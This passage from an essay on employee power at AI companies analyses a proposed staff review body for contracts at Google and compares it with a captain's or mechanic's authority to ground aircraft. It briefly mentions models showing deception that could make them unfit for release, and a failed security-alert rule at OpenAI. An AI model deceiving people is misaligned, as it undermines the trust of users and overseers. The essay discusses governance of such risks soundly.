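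If a contract might cross either limit, the body reviews it before the company signs. It has ten business days after receiving complete documents, and can take up to ten more with written notice. If it doesn't respond by the deadline, the contract goes ahead. If it finds a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can overrule it, and they must explain why in writing. One clause requires the explanation before the contract proceeds, while another allows 30 days. The longer period may be meant for contracts already running, but a company in a hurry could read it as permission to sign before explaining.

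Everyone who works on the AI concerned receives a yearly report on the outcome. It gives the number of contracts reviewed, breaches found and findings overruled, and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive made the decision. It leaves out the reasons and any confidential details. Employees can also ask about their own project, and may leave it without penalty if leadership has overruled a finding there. Management can dissolve the body, but must give the same staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

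Turner wanted to stop a contract, but the body Turner designed can block only changes to the monitoring that shows how customers use the AI. In the terms used above, staff get a strong right to be heard, a narrow right to refuse and almost no right to block. Turner kept the body advisory and the delays short to make the plan easier for Google to accept. The plan puts pressure on executives through publicity inside the company, since an executive who overrules three findings knows that colleagues will see the number. That may not be much pressure at a company that has already ignored several petitions. A contract signed the week after one report could also run for nearly a year before it appears in the next.

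The design depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the body's members and can remove them with a written explanation. A chief scientist who wanted to avoid trouble could appoint people who never find a breach, and the report would then show a perfect record. If the chief scientist leaves, the body's chair takes over the appointments, which protects a good body from a hostile successor but would also preserve a bad body.

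### What a pilot can stop

Aviation has long let some employees stop dangerous work. Under American rules, the captain has the final say over how to operate the aircraft. At scheduled airlines, the captain and a ground dispatcher, both government-licensed, share responsibility for letting a flight leave. If either thinks the flight is unsafe, it should not leave, regardless of commercial commitments. Bommasani and colleagues describe how aviation staff can also report hazards confidentially to NASA, which collects the reports for the aviation regulator.

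Airline mechanics can keep an unsafe plane on the ground, and airlines still fly every day, which counts against the fear that such a power would bring a business to a halt. The fear that employees would use it as bargaining leverage has more support. In 2019 a federal judge ordered the unions of American Airlines' mechanics to stop a slowdown that the company said was meant to win leverage in contract talks. Mechanics could still ground unsafe planes under the order.

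A captain who sees a warning light knows who decides how to respond. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, which failed in September partly because people were unsure whether anyone should stop the run.

A captain also has written limits to apply, such as the minimum visibility for a landing and a list of equipment that may be out of order. There is no comparable standard for how much deception makes a model unfit for release, so a researcher's refusal would rest much more on personal judgement. The captain is on board and faces the same danger as the passengers, while a researcher who owns company stock may profit from taking the risk. Grounding a flight delays a few hundred people by some hours, whereas delaying a model can affect millions of users and let a rival release first.

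The captain's authority covers only whether the flight is safe. A cargo pilot cannot use it to ground a safe aircraft because he or she dislikes the customer. The comparison with aviation therefore gives some support to a researcher who wants to hold back a model that has failed its tests, but it doesn't support one who wants Google to refuse to work with the Pentagon.
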